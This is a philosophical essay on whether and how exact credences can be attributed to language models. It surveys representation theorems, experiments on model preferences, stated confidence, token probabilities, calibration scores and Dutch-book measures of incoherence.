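Savage's theorem gives a unique probability function only on the assumption that a consequence has the same utility in every state. The economist Robert Aumann pressed Savage on this in a letter of 1971, with the case of a man whose wife is about to undergo a dangerous operation. The man would rather bet on her survival than on her death, but perhaps only because money would mean little to him without her. An interpreter who assumes that a dollar is worth the same to him either way might give him a credence of 0.8 that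 she will survive and 0.2 that she will die. Another might give him 0.5 and 0.5, multiply all his utilities by 1.6 if she survives, and multiply them by 0.4 if she dies. For any utility *u*,

0.8·u = 0.5·(1.6·u) and 0.2·u = 0.5·(0.4·u),

so every act has the same expected utility on both interpretations. Not even an infinite record of his choices would tell them apart. Savage's axioms don't help, because the rescaling changes how much he prefers one consequence to another, never which he prefers. Echenique and Saito also have a test that allows utility to depend on the state. Choices that pass it fit every assignment of probabilities that gives no state zero, since the utilities can always make up the difference.

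Lyle Zynda found another kind of rival in "Representation Theorems and Realism about Degrees of Belief" (2000). Suppose someone who maximises expected utility has a credence of 0.7 that Fincher directed the film. Multiplying each of her credences by 9 and adding 1 gives degrees of belief that run from 1 to 10, and this one becomes 7.3. If she now weights utilities by her degree of belief minus 1, she makes the same choices as before. But her degrees of belief that Fincher directed the film and that he didn't now add up to 11. We therefore can't infer from her preferences that her degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability.

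One could reply that 0.7 and 7.3 describe the same state on different scales, as Celsius and Fahrenheit do for temperature. Jennifer Carr's *Subjective Probability and the Content/Attitude Distinction* develops a theory of this kind, which treats describing someone's attitudes as a form of measurement. The choice of a temperature scale is conventional, but the relations between temperatures that the scale preserves are not. If credence works the same way, Zynda's example is less threatening, because on both scales the woman is exactly as confident of Fincher as she is of winning a lottery in which 70 of 100 tickets win. But some things we might want to say with exact numbers then become conventional too. As Carr points out, we needn't say that a day at 80°F is twice as hot as one at 40°F, and by the same reasoning we needn't say that someone with a credence of 0.8 is twice as confident as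 someone with a credence of 0.4.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), describe a Zen monk so serene that he is indifferent between all outcomes. He can still be more confident of rain than of snow. But every probability function fits his preferences equally well, so his credences can't consist in his preferences. An interpretationist could appeal to what the monk says, but then she is no longer working from preferences alone. Or she could appeal to what he would choose if he did want something, but then she has to assume that acquiring a desire would not change his credences. Many people think language models are rather like the monk, well informed and wanting nothing. If they are right, there are no preferences from which Ramsey's method could derive a model's credences.

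Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg (2011) reject the whole approach in "Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory". Psychologists have repeatedly found that people's preferences violate the axioms, so the theorems don't apply to actual people. Even if someone's preferences did obey the axioms, it would follow only that she acts as if she had certain credences and maximised expected utility, not that she really does so. One could define credences as whatever numbers the theorem yields, but those numbers might have little to do with the states that respond to her evidence and figure in her reasoning.

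The "as if" objection is weaker against interpretationists than against those who think of credences as inner states. In *Betting on Theories* (1993), Patrick Maher held that it is correct to attribute certain probabilities and utilities to someone if they belong to an interpretation that makes good enough sense of her preferences, and better sense than any rival. He thought there was no further fact about whether she really has those credences. An interpreter can also use this approach to choose a credence for the man whose wife is having the operation. If the surgeon told him that her chances were even, and he has no reason to doubt it, then 0.5 makes better sense of him than 0.8. In that case the interpreter chooses between the two numbers using the man's evidence rather than his preferences.

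Edward Elliott's "A Representation Theorem for Frequently Irrational Agents" (2017) allows for agents who violate Savage's axioms. Their credences need not obey the axioms of probability, and they may miss logical consequences and often fail to maximise expected utility. Elliott derives their credences from their preferences among a limited class of simple gambles, the only ones over which they must maximise expected utility. His theorem therefore fits language models better than Savage's, but it gives a model exact credences only if the model has a rich and orderly set of preferences among those gambles.

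### The preferences of language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), looked for such order in 23 chat models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10%, and had the models choose between pairs of them. There are 124,750 possible pairs, so a program picked out the most informative ones. It presented each pair in both orders, usually ten times per prompt. Mazeika and colleagues then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome *x* varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), so that

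P(x preferred to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The larger models were more consistent. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, with *x* preferred to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, compared with 25% for random choices. As models grew, the utility they gave a lottery, such as a 50% chance of $100, came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. The same happened when the prompt left the probabilities out. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election roughly equalled the probability-weighted average for individual candidates. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-utility option a little over 60% of the time.

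The election example comes close to measuring a credence. Suppose only two Democrats could win, and the model gives their victories utilities of 2 and 0 and "a Democrat wins" a utility of 1.5. Its credence that the first candidate wins if a Democrat does must then be 0.75. But these are preferences among propositions, as in Jeffrey's theory, and even a perfect ranking of propositions generally doesn't determine exact probabilities. The scale of the fitted utilities depends on the assumption that the random variation is normally distributed. If Mazeika and colleagues had assumed a different distribution, the gaps between the three utilities might have been different, which could have changed the credence of 0.75.

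Ramsey's method also needs a point of indifference, and language models show indifference in an odd way. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o chose whichever option was labelled "A". It consistently chose the money when the amount was raised to $10,000, and the car when the amount was lowered to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues interpret always choosing "A" as indifference, and support this by showing that the utilities they estimate predict other choices better when they average over both orders of the options. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) would count the same behaviour as a failure. It treats token probabilities as stable preferences only if the labels make no difference, so that "A" and "B" each get a probability of one half when they stand for the same investment.

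Even on the more generous interpretation, this may not be the kind of indifference Ramsey needs. Someone exactly indifferent between $3,000 and a car would prefer $3,100 to the car. If GPT-4o kept choosing "A" at both $2,500 and $4,000, it would be insensitive to the difference rather than exactly indifferent at one amount. If a model did the same with every lottery with a winning probability between 0.65 and 0.8, its choices would not give it an exact credence in Fincher.

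Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, in *Incoherent Values?* (2026), doubt that the preferences are as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues suggest. They took outcomes from the earlier study and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which gave them 100 usable ladders of seven steps. Models then chose between each step and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A coherent model should never choose a better version of an outcome less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the models' seven-step curves passed this test. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time. Larger models did not do consistently better. With reasoning on, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini 74.3%. Reasoning helped all three sizes of GPT-5.4, and raised the smallest from 25.3% to 58.2%.

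The test is severe because one small dip anywhere in a curve counts as failure. The base version of GLM-4.5 passed only 10.1% of the time, although curves that moved in a single direction fitted its choices very well, so many of its dips must have been slight. Such dips hardly matter for estimating roughly what a model values, but they would matter a good deal for assigning it an exact credence. If a model took the lottery at a chance of 0.71, the Fincher ticket at 0.72 and the lottery again at 0.73, it would have more than one switching point, and Ramsey's method would not determine which of them was its credence. Ajayi and colleagues varied how good the outcomes were, not their chances, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

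A model may also treat known and unknown chances differently. Andrews cites Tak and colleagues (2026), who found that language models are averse to ambiguity, meaning they avoid gambles whose probabilities they don't know. Suppose a model values a ticket on Fincher as much as a 0.65 chance of the prize, and a ticket against him as much as a 0.25 chance. These add up to only 0.9. Either the model's credences don't add up to 1, or they do and it values both tickets less because it dislikes unknown odds. Matching tickets with lotteries can't show which explanation is right.

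### Bets, decisions and stated confidence

An interpreter who can't get an exact credence from choices alone could check whether the choices match the probabilities the model reports. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models estimated their chances of succeeding at tasks and decided whether to accept contracts to attempt them. Their decisions were approximately rational given their estimates. Part of the test was whether they accepted contracts only when the estimate exceeded some threshold. A result like this supports the order of the estimates more than their exact values, because if every estimate were ten points too high, a threshold ten points higher would predict the same decisions.

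The size of a model's bet is also evidence of its confidence. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), a pilot study with fictional money, models were right about 99% of the time when they bet 40,000 coins or more, and much less often when they bet very little. Inferring a credence from a stake requires knowing how the model values coins. At even odds, someone with a credence of 0.7 stakes 40% of her money if her utility is logarithmic, but all of it if she cares only about the expected number of coins. A bet may also be tactical. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a separate model compared debaters' bets with their private reasoning and noted any mention of betting strategy.

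A model may not care about fictional money at all. Yamin, Tang and colleagues, in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), consider any particular assumption about a model's utilities hard to justify, so they devised tests that require none. They had models report the probability that a patient had a condition and, in a separate conversation, decide what to do about the same patient. If the reported probability is the belief behind the decision, the decision should not help predict whether the patient is ill once the reported probability is known. Suppose a model reports 0.3 for each of 200 patients but orders a test for half of them, and those it tests turn out to be ill more often than the rest. Then its decisions reflect information that its reports leave out. The model's choices should also shift steadily towards actions that are better for ill patients as the reported probability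 rises.

Across four medical settings, the models' decisions contained information missing from their reports, but the discrepancies were small for the strongest models. That is encouraging for interpreting the reports as beliefs, but less helpful for fixing exact values. When there are only two states, such as ill and healthy, both tests depend only on the order of the reported probabilities. If someone squared every report, so that 0.7 became 0.49 and 0.3 became 0.09, the squared figures would pass whenever the originals did. Yamin and colleagues also have to rule out utilities that vary with the patient's description, because with those they could explain any pattern of decisions without attributing beliefs about illness to the model.

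Smolin and Wilder come closer to Ramsey's method, because some of their prompts specify what is at stake. They gave models 500 cases from each of three domains: screening for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Some prompts told the model to act if the probability exceeded a threshold, such as 33%. Others made missing a case twice as bad as a false alarm, and others offered a bet at two to one. Someone who maximises expected utility would decide the same way in all three versions.

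For the most capable models, a single degree of belief inferred from the probability reports predicted the decisions well, and one inferred from the decisions predicted the reports. The predictions put between 80% and 95% of comparisons in the right order. They also held for prompt types and domains that Smolin and Wilder had left out when fitting their statistical model. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. This is the best evidence so far that some language models have something like a stable degree of confidence behind both their reports and their choices.

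It still doesn't single out a number. To predict decisions across different prompts, Smolin and Wilder add a threshold to the equation that they fit to single decisions:

logit P(act) = α + β·[logit(z) − logit(τ)],

where *z* is again the inferred degree of belief and τ is the threshold that the prompt implies. If α is 0, the model is equally likely to act or not when τ equals *z*, and its switching point is its credence, just as in Ramsey's example. But α is free to vary. With α = 0.5 and β = 2, a model that switches at a threshold of 0.75 has a degree of belief of only 0.70. An interpreter could say that it has a credence of 0.70 and is a little too eager to act, or that it has a credence of 0.75 and isn't. Its decisions fit both descriptions, so the choice between them again rests on the assumption that reported probabilities equal *z* on average.

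Researchers could at least locate the switching point precisely by offering the same choice to many copies of a model. Suppose a model chooses the lottery over the Fincher ticket 50% of the time when the lottery's chance is 0.73, and 55% of the time when it is 0.74. A few thousand runs at each setting would reliably detect the difference. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that tests of this general kind give different results with different prompts, domains and versions of a model. If rewording the offer moved the switching point from 0.73 to 0.78, more runs would estimate each figure better but would not show which, if either, was the model's credence.

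## Reading a number from reports, repeated answers and token probabilities

Ramsey's method needs a long series of choices, which most researchers who publish a model's confidence don't collect. Instead, they ask the model how confident it is, count how often it gives each answer over repeated trials, or look up the probability of a word such as "Yes". An interpreter could use these techniques even for a model without preferences. But the resulting number is a credence only if it is connected to what the model believes.

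### Asking the model

If a model says it is "75%" confident, that figure is its credence only if the credence determines which figure it gives. Keeling and Street object that the program draws the figure at random, so even a model with a credence of 0.75 would answer "75%" partly by chance.

This rules out reading a credence directly off a single report, but reports can still be evidence. Keeling and Street go on to consider asking 100 times. If the commonest figure is 95% and nearly all the rest lie between 93% and 97%, it is plausible that the model is about 95% sure, just as a person's reports might vary around her real confidence. A researcher with access to token probabilities can even skip the draws. One technique in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts the model's answer with a zero and a decimal point, reads the probability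 of each possible next digit *d*, and takes the average

c = Σ P(d)·(d/10 + 0.05).

The 0.05 puts each digit in the middle of its interval, so a 7 counts as 0.75. If 7 has a probability of 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 9 has 0.1, then *c* is 0.80.

Averaging is less helpful when a model reasons before it reports. Smolin and Wilder had a Gemma model and a DeepSeek model reason about the same case five times, and drew several probability reports after each piece of reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation in the reports on a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. If credences belong to conversations, these conversations may have reached different credences, and the average of all the reports might not be the credence of any of them.

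The confidence a model reports can also depend on when it is asked. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares the confidence that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported before and after solving a problem. It groups answers by reported confidence and measures calibration error, the average gap between a group's confidence and the share of its answers that are right. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rose from 0.34 before solving to 0.47 after. The shifts on trivia questions were smaller. An interpreter needn't treat such a shift as a fault in the technique, since working through a problem may well make someone more confident, rightly or wrongly.

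### Counting answers

Suppose a researcher asks a language model in 100 separate conversations who directed *Fight Club*, and it answers "David Fincher" 40 times, "Sofia Coppola" 35 times and "Quentin Tarantino" 25 times. She infers that the model's credence in Fincher is about 0.40. She is right only if the model's confidence in each answer matches how often it gives that answer.

Suppose someone is 60% confident that a biased coin will land heads on each toss, and wants to guess right as often as possible. She should always guess heads, because she can then expect to be right 60% of the time. If she guesses heads on 60% of tosses and tails on the rest, she can expect to be right only 52% of the time. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, use a biased coin to separate three things that a model's output probabilities might reflect: how often people write "heads", which guess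 is best, and how likely heads is. A model that always gave the best guess would output "heads" every time, whether its credence was 0.6 or 0.99.

Keeling and Street raise a different problem, which is that the frequencies depend on settings the user chooses. The network first gives each token a score, called a logit. The program then turns the logits *x* into probabilities with the formula

p_k = e^(x_k/T) / Σ e^(x_i/T),

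where *T* is the temperature. Suppose "Yes" leads "No" by one logit and no other token has any real chance. The share of "Yes" is then 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5 and 0.62 at 2. The weights are the same in all three cases. If the model has a credence, it is presumably encoded in the weights, so at most one of these numbers can be it.

If "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers and "Yes" is ahead, changing the temperature can't push the probability of "Yes" below one half. Nor can it change the order of two propositions whose "Yes" leads by different amounts. An interpreter can therefore still tell which proposition the model favours more strongly, but the exact number depends on the temperature the user sets.

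The method of drawing tokens causes similar trouble. Top-k sampling draws only from the *k* most probable tokens. Top-p sampling draws only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold *p*. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.73 and *p* is 0.7, the set contains only "Yes", so the setting makes the model give that answer every time.

Keeling and Street suggest setting both the temperature and *p* to 1. A temperature of 1 is typically used in training, and a *p* of 1 keeps every token in the draw, so the answers appear with the probabilities that the network learned. These settings stop the user from distorting any signal of the model's credence, but they don't show that the answer frequencies contain one. Keeling and Street still see no positive rationale for treating the frequencies as credences. Such a rationale would have to explain why a credence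 about a film should show up in learned estimates of the next token.

With these settings, counting one-word answers is just a slow way to estimate token probabilities. If the probability of "Yes" is 0.73, a hundred trials usually give a figure within about nine percentage points of it. Getting within one point as reliably would take about 7,600 trials.

### The probability of "Yes"

A researcher who can see the token probabilities can enter "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and look up the probability of "Yes" instead of counting repeated answers. To infer the model's credence in the proposition from that probability, she needs what Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. They reject the three they consider.

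Suppose "Yes" has a probability of 0.50, and other affirmative tokens, such as "yes" and "absolutely", have 0.10 between them. "No" and its equivalents have 0.20, "probably" has 0.15, and irrelevant tokens such as "triangle" have the remaining 0.05. Write *s* for the prompt that asks whether *X* is true. The simple bridge principle is

cr(X) = P(Yes | s),

which gives 0.50. This is arbitrary, because "absolutely" affirms the proposition as much as "Yes" does. The additive bridge principle counts every affirmative token:

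cr(X) = Σ P(t | s), summing over all affirmative tokens *t*.

This gives 0.60. But the tokens for "no" add up to only 0.20, so the two sides together make 0.80, and the rest has gone to tokens that neither affirm nor deny. The normalised bridge principle leaves those tokens out:

cr(X) = P(affirmative | s) / [P(affirmative | s) + P(negative | s)].

This gives 0.60/0.80, or 0.75.

Keeling and Street accept that there is a reason to ignore "triangle", which expresses no attitude to the proposition, but that reason doesn't apply to "probably", which does. To include "probably", the researcher would have to combine two scales, the word's probability and the degree of confidence it expresses, and Keeling and Street see no obvious way to do this. Even turning such words into numbers is difficult. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) recounts that when people say what percentage "possible" stands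 for, their answers split between figures near zero and figures near fifty.

Even if someone found a principle that handled all these tokens, the researcher could have asked "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", which means the same as the original wording but can give a different probability. Keeling and Street think it would be arbitrary to privilege either wording. They consider combining results from many wordings, but say this would need its own explanation of why the combined result should track the credence.

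### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, defend a formula that is almost the same as the normalised bridge principle. They put every proposition *p* into the question "Is it the case that *p*?" Let as(p) be the total probability of all the ways of assenting, including longer ones such as "I couldn't agree more", and let ds(p) be the total for all the ways of dissenting. Then

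cr(p) = as(p) / [as(p) + ds(p)].

They call the link between assent and belief the Minimal Assent Connection. For practical purposes, they allow an approximation that uses only "yes" and "no", but say its accuracy must be checked for each model. The definition assigns a credence to any proposition that fits into the question, without assuming anything about the model's desires.

Hofweber and colleagues count only plain assent towards a model's credence and deliberately leave out words like "probably". They treat any expression of certainty or doubt as a separate comment on the model's own state. In their view, a model should output "I am certain that *p*" only if its credence in *p* is very high, and a model that breaks this rule is arguably irrational. If the phrase helped to determine the credence, it would be harder to say that the two didn't match.

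The motive is reasonable, but the formula can give odd results. Suppose a model outputs "Probably" with probability 0.90, "Yes" with 0.05 and "No" with 0.05. The formula gives a credence of 0.5 because it uses only "Yes" and "No", which together make up a tenth of the model's answers. Almost anyone interpreting the model would conclude that it leaned towards yes.

Hofweber and colleagues limit their proposal to what they call revealed belief, because it would fail for a model that could lie. They also deny that models with only pretraining generally have beliefs, because a belief is defective if it is false, but a pretrained model's internal states are defective only if they predict text badly. Later training that rewards truthful answers can give those states the further aim of being true, and they can then count as beliefs.

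### Rewording and post-training

The Minimal Assent Connection stipulates one wording of the question. An interpretationist would want to know why answers to "Is it the case that *p*?" should count while answers to "Is it true that *p*?" should not. The choice would be harmless if the wording hardly affected the number.

In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a small test with 100 trivia questions, asking two models to rate the same answers again using equivalent prompts. The scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of them crossed a threshold of 0.8. Given shifts of that size, the scores can support describing a model as "fairly confident", but not assigning it an exact degree of belief.

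In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) found much larger changes in token probabilities. They took answers that five open models had already given and computed how probable each answer's tokens were after different prompts. The average token probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt, which also asked for a probability. These are probabilities of a particular answer, such as "David Fincher", and not of "Yes", so they test the Minimal Assent Connection only indirectly. A model that is sure of a fact may also give some probability to other ways of phrasing it.

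Changing the prompt can change how models rank answers by confidence, as well as the scale of the scores. When Kim and Kang changed the prompt, the chance that a right answer would score higher than a wrong one rose from 0.57 to 0.76. The models' stated confidence also depended on how the answer was worded. It rose by 0.11 when Kim and Kang supplied a correct answer in its standard form instead of as a listed alternative name, although both forms were correct.

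Post-training creates a deeper problem, because Hofweber and colleagues rely on it to give models beliefs. Suppose developers reward a true answer with 1 and a false answer with 0, and the model can't distinguish a given question from others of which 73% have the answer "Yes". On average "Yes" then earns 0.73 and "No" earns 0.27, so the reward pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 1. In practice, as Wagner and Abend note, developers also penalise the model for moving away from its earlier probabilities. With the usual form of penalty, given a weight β, the best compromise multiplies the earlier odds of "Yes" by

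e^((0.73 − 0.27)/β).

If the probability of "Yes" started at 0.73, it rises to about 0.87 when β is 0.5 and above 0.99 when β is 0.1. The model has the same information about the question in each case, but the Minimal Assent Connection would assign it different credences. Training for truthfulness may therefore give a model beliefs while making the probability of "Yes" a worse guide to their strength.

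Post-training also weakens the case for a temperature of 1. That setting recovers the probabilities a network learned, but after post-training the network is no longer simply estimating which token comes next in a text. Kim and Kang's results are consistent with this worry but don't establish it. The prompt reliably changed the gap in calibration error between stated confidence and token probability in 19 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, but in only 11 when they used versions of the models without post-training.

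### How far the techniques agree

Early research made the techniques look promising. In 2022 Kadavath and colleagues had models judge whether a proposed answer was true, and found that suitable prompts could yield calibrated probabilities. Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that chat models' stated confidence was better calibrated than probabilities estimated from repeated answers. Later studies ranked the techniques differently, and Kim and Kang offer one reason. In 8 of their 20 combinations, changing the prompt used to read token probabilities changed whether those probabilities or stated confidence was better calibrated.

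Disagreement can also arise within a single technique. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. They had decided in advance that a stable quantity should give correlations of at least 0.6 between formats, but the correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25.

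The choice to pass is the most revealing. The prompt gave one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one, and zero for a pass, so someone maximizing expected points would answer whenever her credence was above two-thirds. Yet the models passed in 27% of the responses that stated a confidence of 90 or more. Either the reports or the choices did not match the models' credences, or the models were not choosing to maximize points. All the models in this study were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, and about 87% of their numerical reports were 90 or higher, so the reports varied too little to compare well with the other formats.

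Small models often report high confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), the average stated confidence was 25 to 60 points above the average confidence from token probabilities for the same questions. If a model reports 95% for nearly everything, an interpreter learns very little when it reports 95% about Fincher.

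Studies comparing stated confidence with repeated answers also conflict. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers separated right from wrong answers about twice as well as stated confidence did. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence worked better. In their two models, a right answer had a higher stated confidence than a wrong one about 95% of the time, but greater agreement with three further samples only 77% to 79% of the time. Three samples allow only four levels of agreement, which may explain part of the difference.

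Meyer and colleagues also found that all the samples supported four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. This makes agreement an unreliable way to detect mistakes, but it is no objection to using agreement to measure confidence, since people are often sure of things that are false.

Smolin and Wilder compared how well they could predict a model's other outputs from a single stated probability and from all its remaining outputs together. For the strongest models, the single probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance of all the remaining outputs. It did much worse for weak models, whose decisions also shifted with the framing; they often needed more confidence to act when the prompt presented the same decision as a bet. *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), a study of GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral, found that token probabilities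 only partly explained stated confidence. Its conclusion that current models had no internally coherent sense of confidence is too broad for the best models of 2026.

### How calibrated the numbers are

A known weakness of calibration error is that a forecaster can keep it low by always predicting the overall success rate. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted the scores to fit past accuracy, stated confidence had a lower calibration error than agreement among samples (0.04 against 0.07), mainly because the stated confidence stayed near that rate. Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster gets the lowest expected score by reporting her actual credence.

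ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, used the Brier score to test 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, slightly better than the 0.105 of the one person who took the test. Guessing at random among the four options and always reporting 25% would score 0.1875 on average, and five models did worse than that. On questions that no one could answer without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, good models tended to report 25% although they were right more often. These reports may reflect a convention for marking a guess and not the model's confidence in its chosen option.

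Results for other recent models vary with the task. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors on logical proofs of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.27 for Gemini 3. In one test described in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90–100% confidence in almost all its answers. When the source material was unaltered, the answers in that range had an average stated confidence of 98.5%, but only 82.9% of them were right.

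Some apparent overconfidence comes from faulty tests. When *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected errors in Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult set of questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 45 to 36 points and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 40 to 32.

In Kim and Kang's experiment, stated confidence had an average calibration error of 0.43. Token probability had an average error of about 0.31, both after the bare question and after the prompt that had produced the answer. But it was usually too low after the bare question and always too high after the other prompt, and it is hard to see how one credence could be both too low and too high for the same answers.

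Even perfect calibration data wouldn't show what a model's credences are. GPT-5.6 Sol might have had credences near 0.985 and reported them accurately, in which case it was overconfident, or it might have had credences near 0.83 and reported inflated figures. Its record of right and wrong answers is the same either way. To tell which, an interpreter would have to look at the model's other behaviour, such as whether it checked its answers or accepted bets at long odds.

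### What an interpretationist should say

An interpretationist can agree with Keeling and Street that none of the techniques measures a credence directly, and still use all of them. When a woman tells a friend that she is 75% sure, the friend treats her remark as evidence of her credence and weighs it against how she bets and how often she exaggerates. Reports, repeated answers and token probabilities give an interpreter the same kind of evidence about a model. On this view, the Minimal Assent Connection is mistaken because it defines a model's credence by one piece of evidence, so that no other behaviour could show the figure to be wrong.

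She can also supply part of the rationale that Keeling and Street find missing, because for her it is enough that the number helps to predict the model's behaviour in general. Smolin and Wilder found that the stated probabilities of the most capable models do this, but they didn't test repeated answers or the probability of "Yes" in the same way.

Different techniques may also give different numbers without conflicting. In the *Fight Club* example, a researcher got 0.75 by asking the model, 0.95 by counting its answers and 0.88 from the probability of "True". If the model's credence is 0.75 and it tends to give whichever answer is more likely to be right, it should answer "David Fincher" well over 75% of the time, and the probability of "True" should also be above 0.75. But the interpreter could instead assign a credence of 0.95 and suppose that the model's reports are too low.

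Bets could help her choose. If the model consistently refused to pay 80 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if Fincher directed the film, that would support 0.75 over 0.95, provided the model cared about the money. But if it would pay up to 77 cents, she would have to decide whether to trust the bets or the reports, or settle on a figure in between. None of the techniques determines how much weight the bets and the reports should get.

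## Whether language models' probabilities are coherent enough to interpret

Suppose a language model gives a probability of 0.75 that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* and, in another conversation, a probability of 0.35 that he did not. Either number could be a credence on its own, but the axioms of probability require the two to add up to 1, and they add up to 1.10. An interpreter who wants to assign exact credences that obey the axioms has to change at least one of them.

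For an interpretationist, a model's credences are whatever the best overall interpretation of its behaviour assigns. The model's answer to one question fits a credence of 0.75 in Fincher. Its answer to the other fits 0.35 against Fincher, and so 0.65 in Fincher. Unless something else in its behaviour favours 0.75 or 0.65, there is no exact credence to read off. If credences were inner states that a researcher could measure one at a time, she could record 0.75 and 0.35 and conclude that the model was irrational. An interpretationist can't do this so easily, because without at least approximate coherence it is hard to say which exact credences the model has.

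### Dutch books

In 1937 the statistician Bruno de Finetti connected coherence with betting. Suppose a model will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if an event occurs, at a price equal to the probability it states for that event. If it states 75% that Fincher directed a film and 35% that he didn't, a bettor could sell it one ticket on each outcome, for 75 cents and 35 cents. She would collect $1.10 and pay out exactly $1, whoever directed the film. A set of bets like this, which guarantees the model a loss, is called a Dutch book.

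De Finetti proved that the stated probabilities of a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if there is no Dutch book against them. If some probability function matches all the prices, every bet has an expected profit of zero under that function, so no combination of bets can win in every case. Conversely, if no probability function matches the prices, some combination of bets gives a bettor a sure profit, so the Dutch book test can detect any incoherence.

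Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the size of that profit to measure incoherence. Let p_i be the stated probability of event *i*, and let M_ij be 1 if event *i* occurs in outcome *j* and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor buys b_i tickets on each event, where a negative number means that she sells them, and the sizes of her bets add up to at most one ticket. The measure is the largest profit she can guarantee:

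ℓ(p) = max over b of [ min over j of Σ b_i·(M_ij − p_i) ].

In the Fincher example she sells half a ticket of each kind, collects 55 cents and pays out 50, so the measure is 0.05. It also equals the largest gap between a stated probability and its counterpart in the nearest coherent forecast *q*:

ℓ(p) = min over coherent q of [ max over i of |q_i − p_i| ].

Here the nearest coherent forecast is 0.70 and 0.30, which differs from each stated number by 0.05. If that forecast is right, every ticket is mispriced by at most 0.05, so a bettor limited to one ticket has an expected profit of at most 0.05 and can't guarantee more. A minimax theorem shows that she can always guarantee a profit equal to the gap between the stated numbers and the nearest coherent forecast. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) gives a short proof and credits the result to earlier work, including a 2002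 paper by Schervish and colleagues.

The gap matters more to an interpreter than the profit, since the model is not really selling tickets. If the measure is 0.05, any coherent credences she assigns must differ from at least one of the model's answers by at least five percentage points.

### Forecasts of stock returns

Andrews and Sarkar gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock, divided by their standard deviation, and asked about the next day's return on the same scale. Cutting the scale at −1, 0 and 1 makes four ranges, which combine into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain. The study used 100 pairs of a stock and a date, and collected 365,100 answers. Andrews and Sarkar asked each question in a separate conversation, and every conversation about the same pair contained the same returns, so the answers for a pair can't have differed because of different evidence.

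The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, allowed an average guaranteed profit of 0.002067 per unit staked. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.001 for 48 of the 100 pairs and at least 0.01 for six. Rounding could explain a profit of at most 0.00005, because the model gave its answers to four decimal places. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, allowed an average of 0.1994. An interpreter can usually find coherent credences within a percentage point of all of GPT-OSS-120B's answers about a stock. With Mistral Small 3.2, she would typically have to change at least one answer by about 20 points, which is enough to turn "fairly confident" into "undecided".

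The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy, with average Brier scores between 0.1966 and 0.2157. Ranking them by coherence and by accuracy still gave similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.9143. But coherent forecasts can be inaccurate. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

Answers were less coherent when questions linked two stocks. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 joint events, such as both stocks falling in the lowest range, the average profit rose by 0.00244. Adding events can never lower this profit, so they also compared sets of eight questions that differed only in how tightly the questions were logically connected. The more tightly connected sets still allowed a profit 0.00097 higher. So even if an interpreter finds credences that fit the answers about one stock, those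 credences may not extend to a wider set of propositions.

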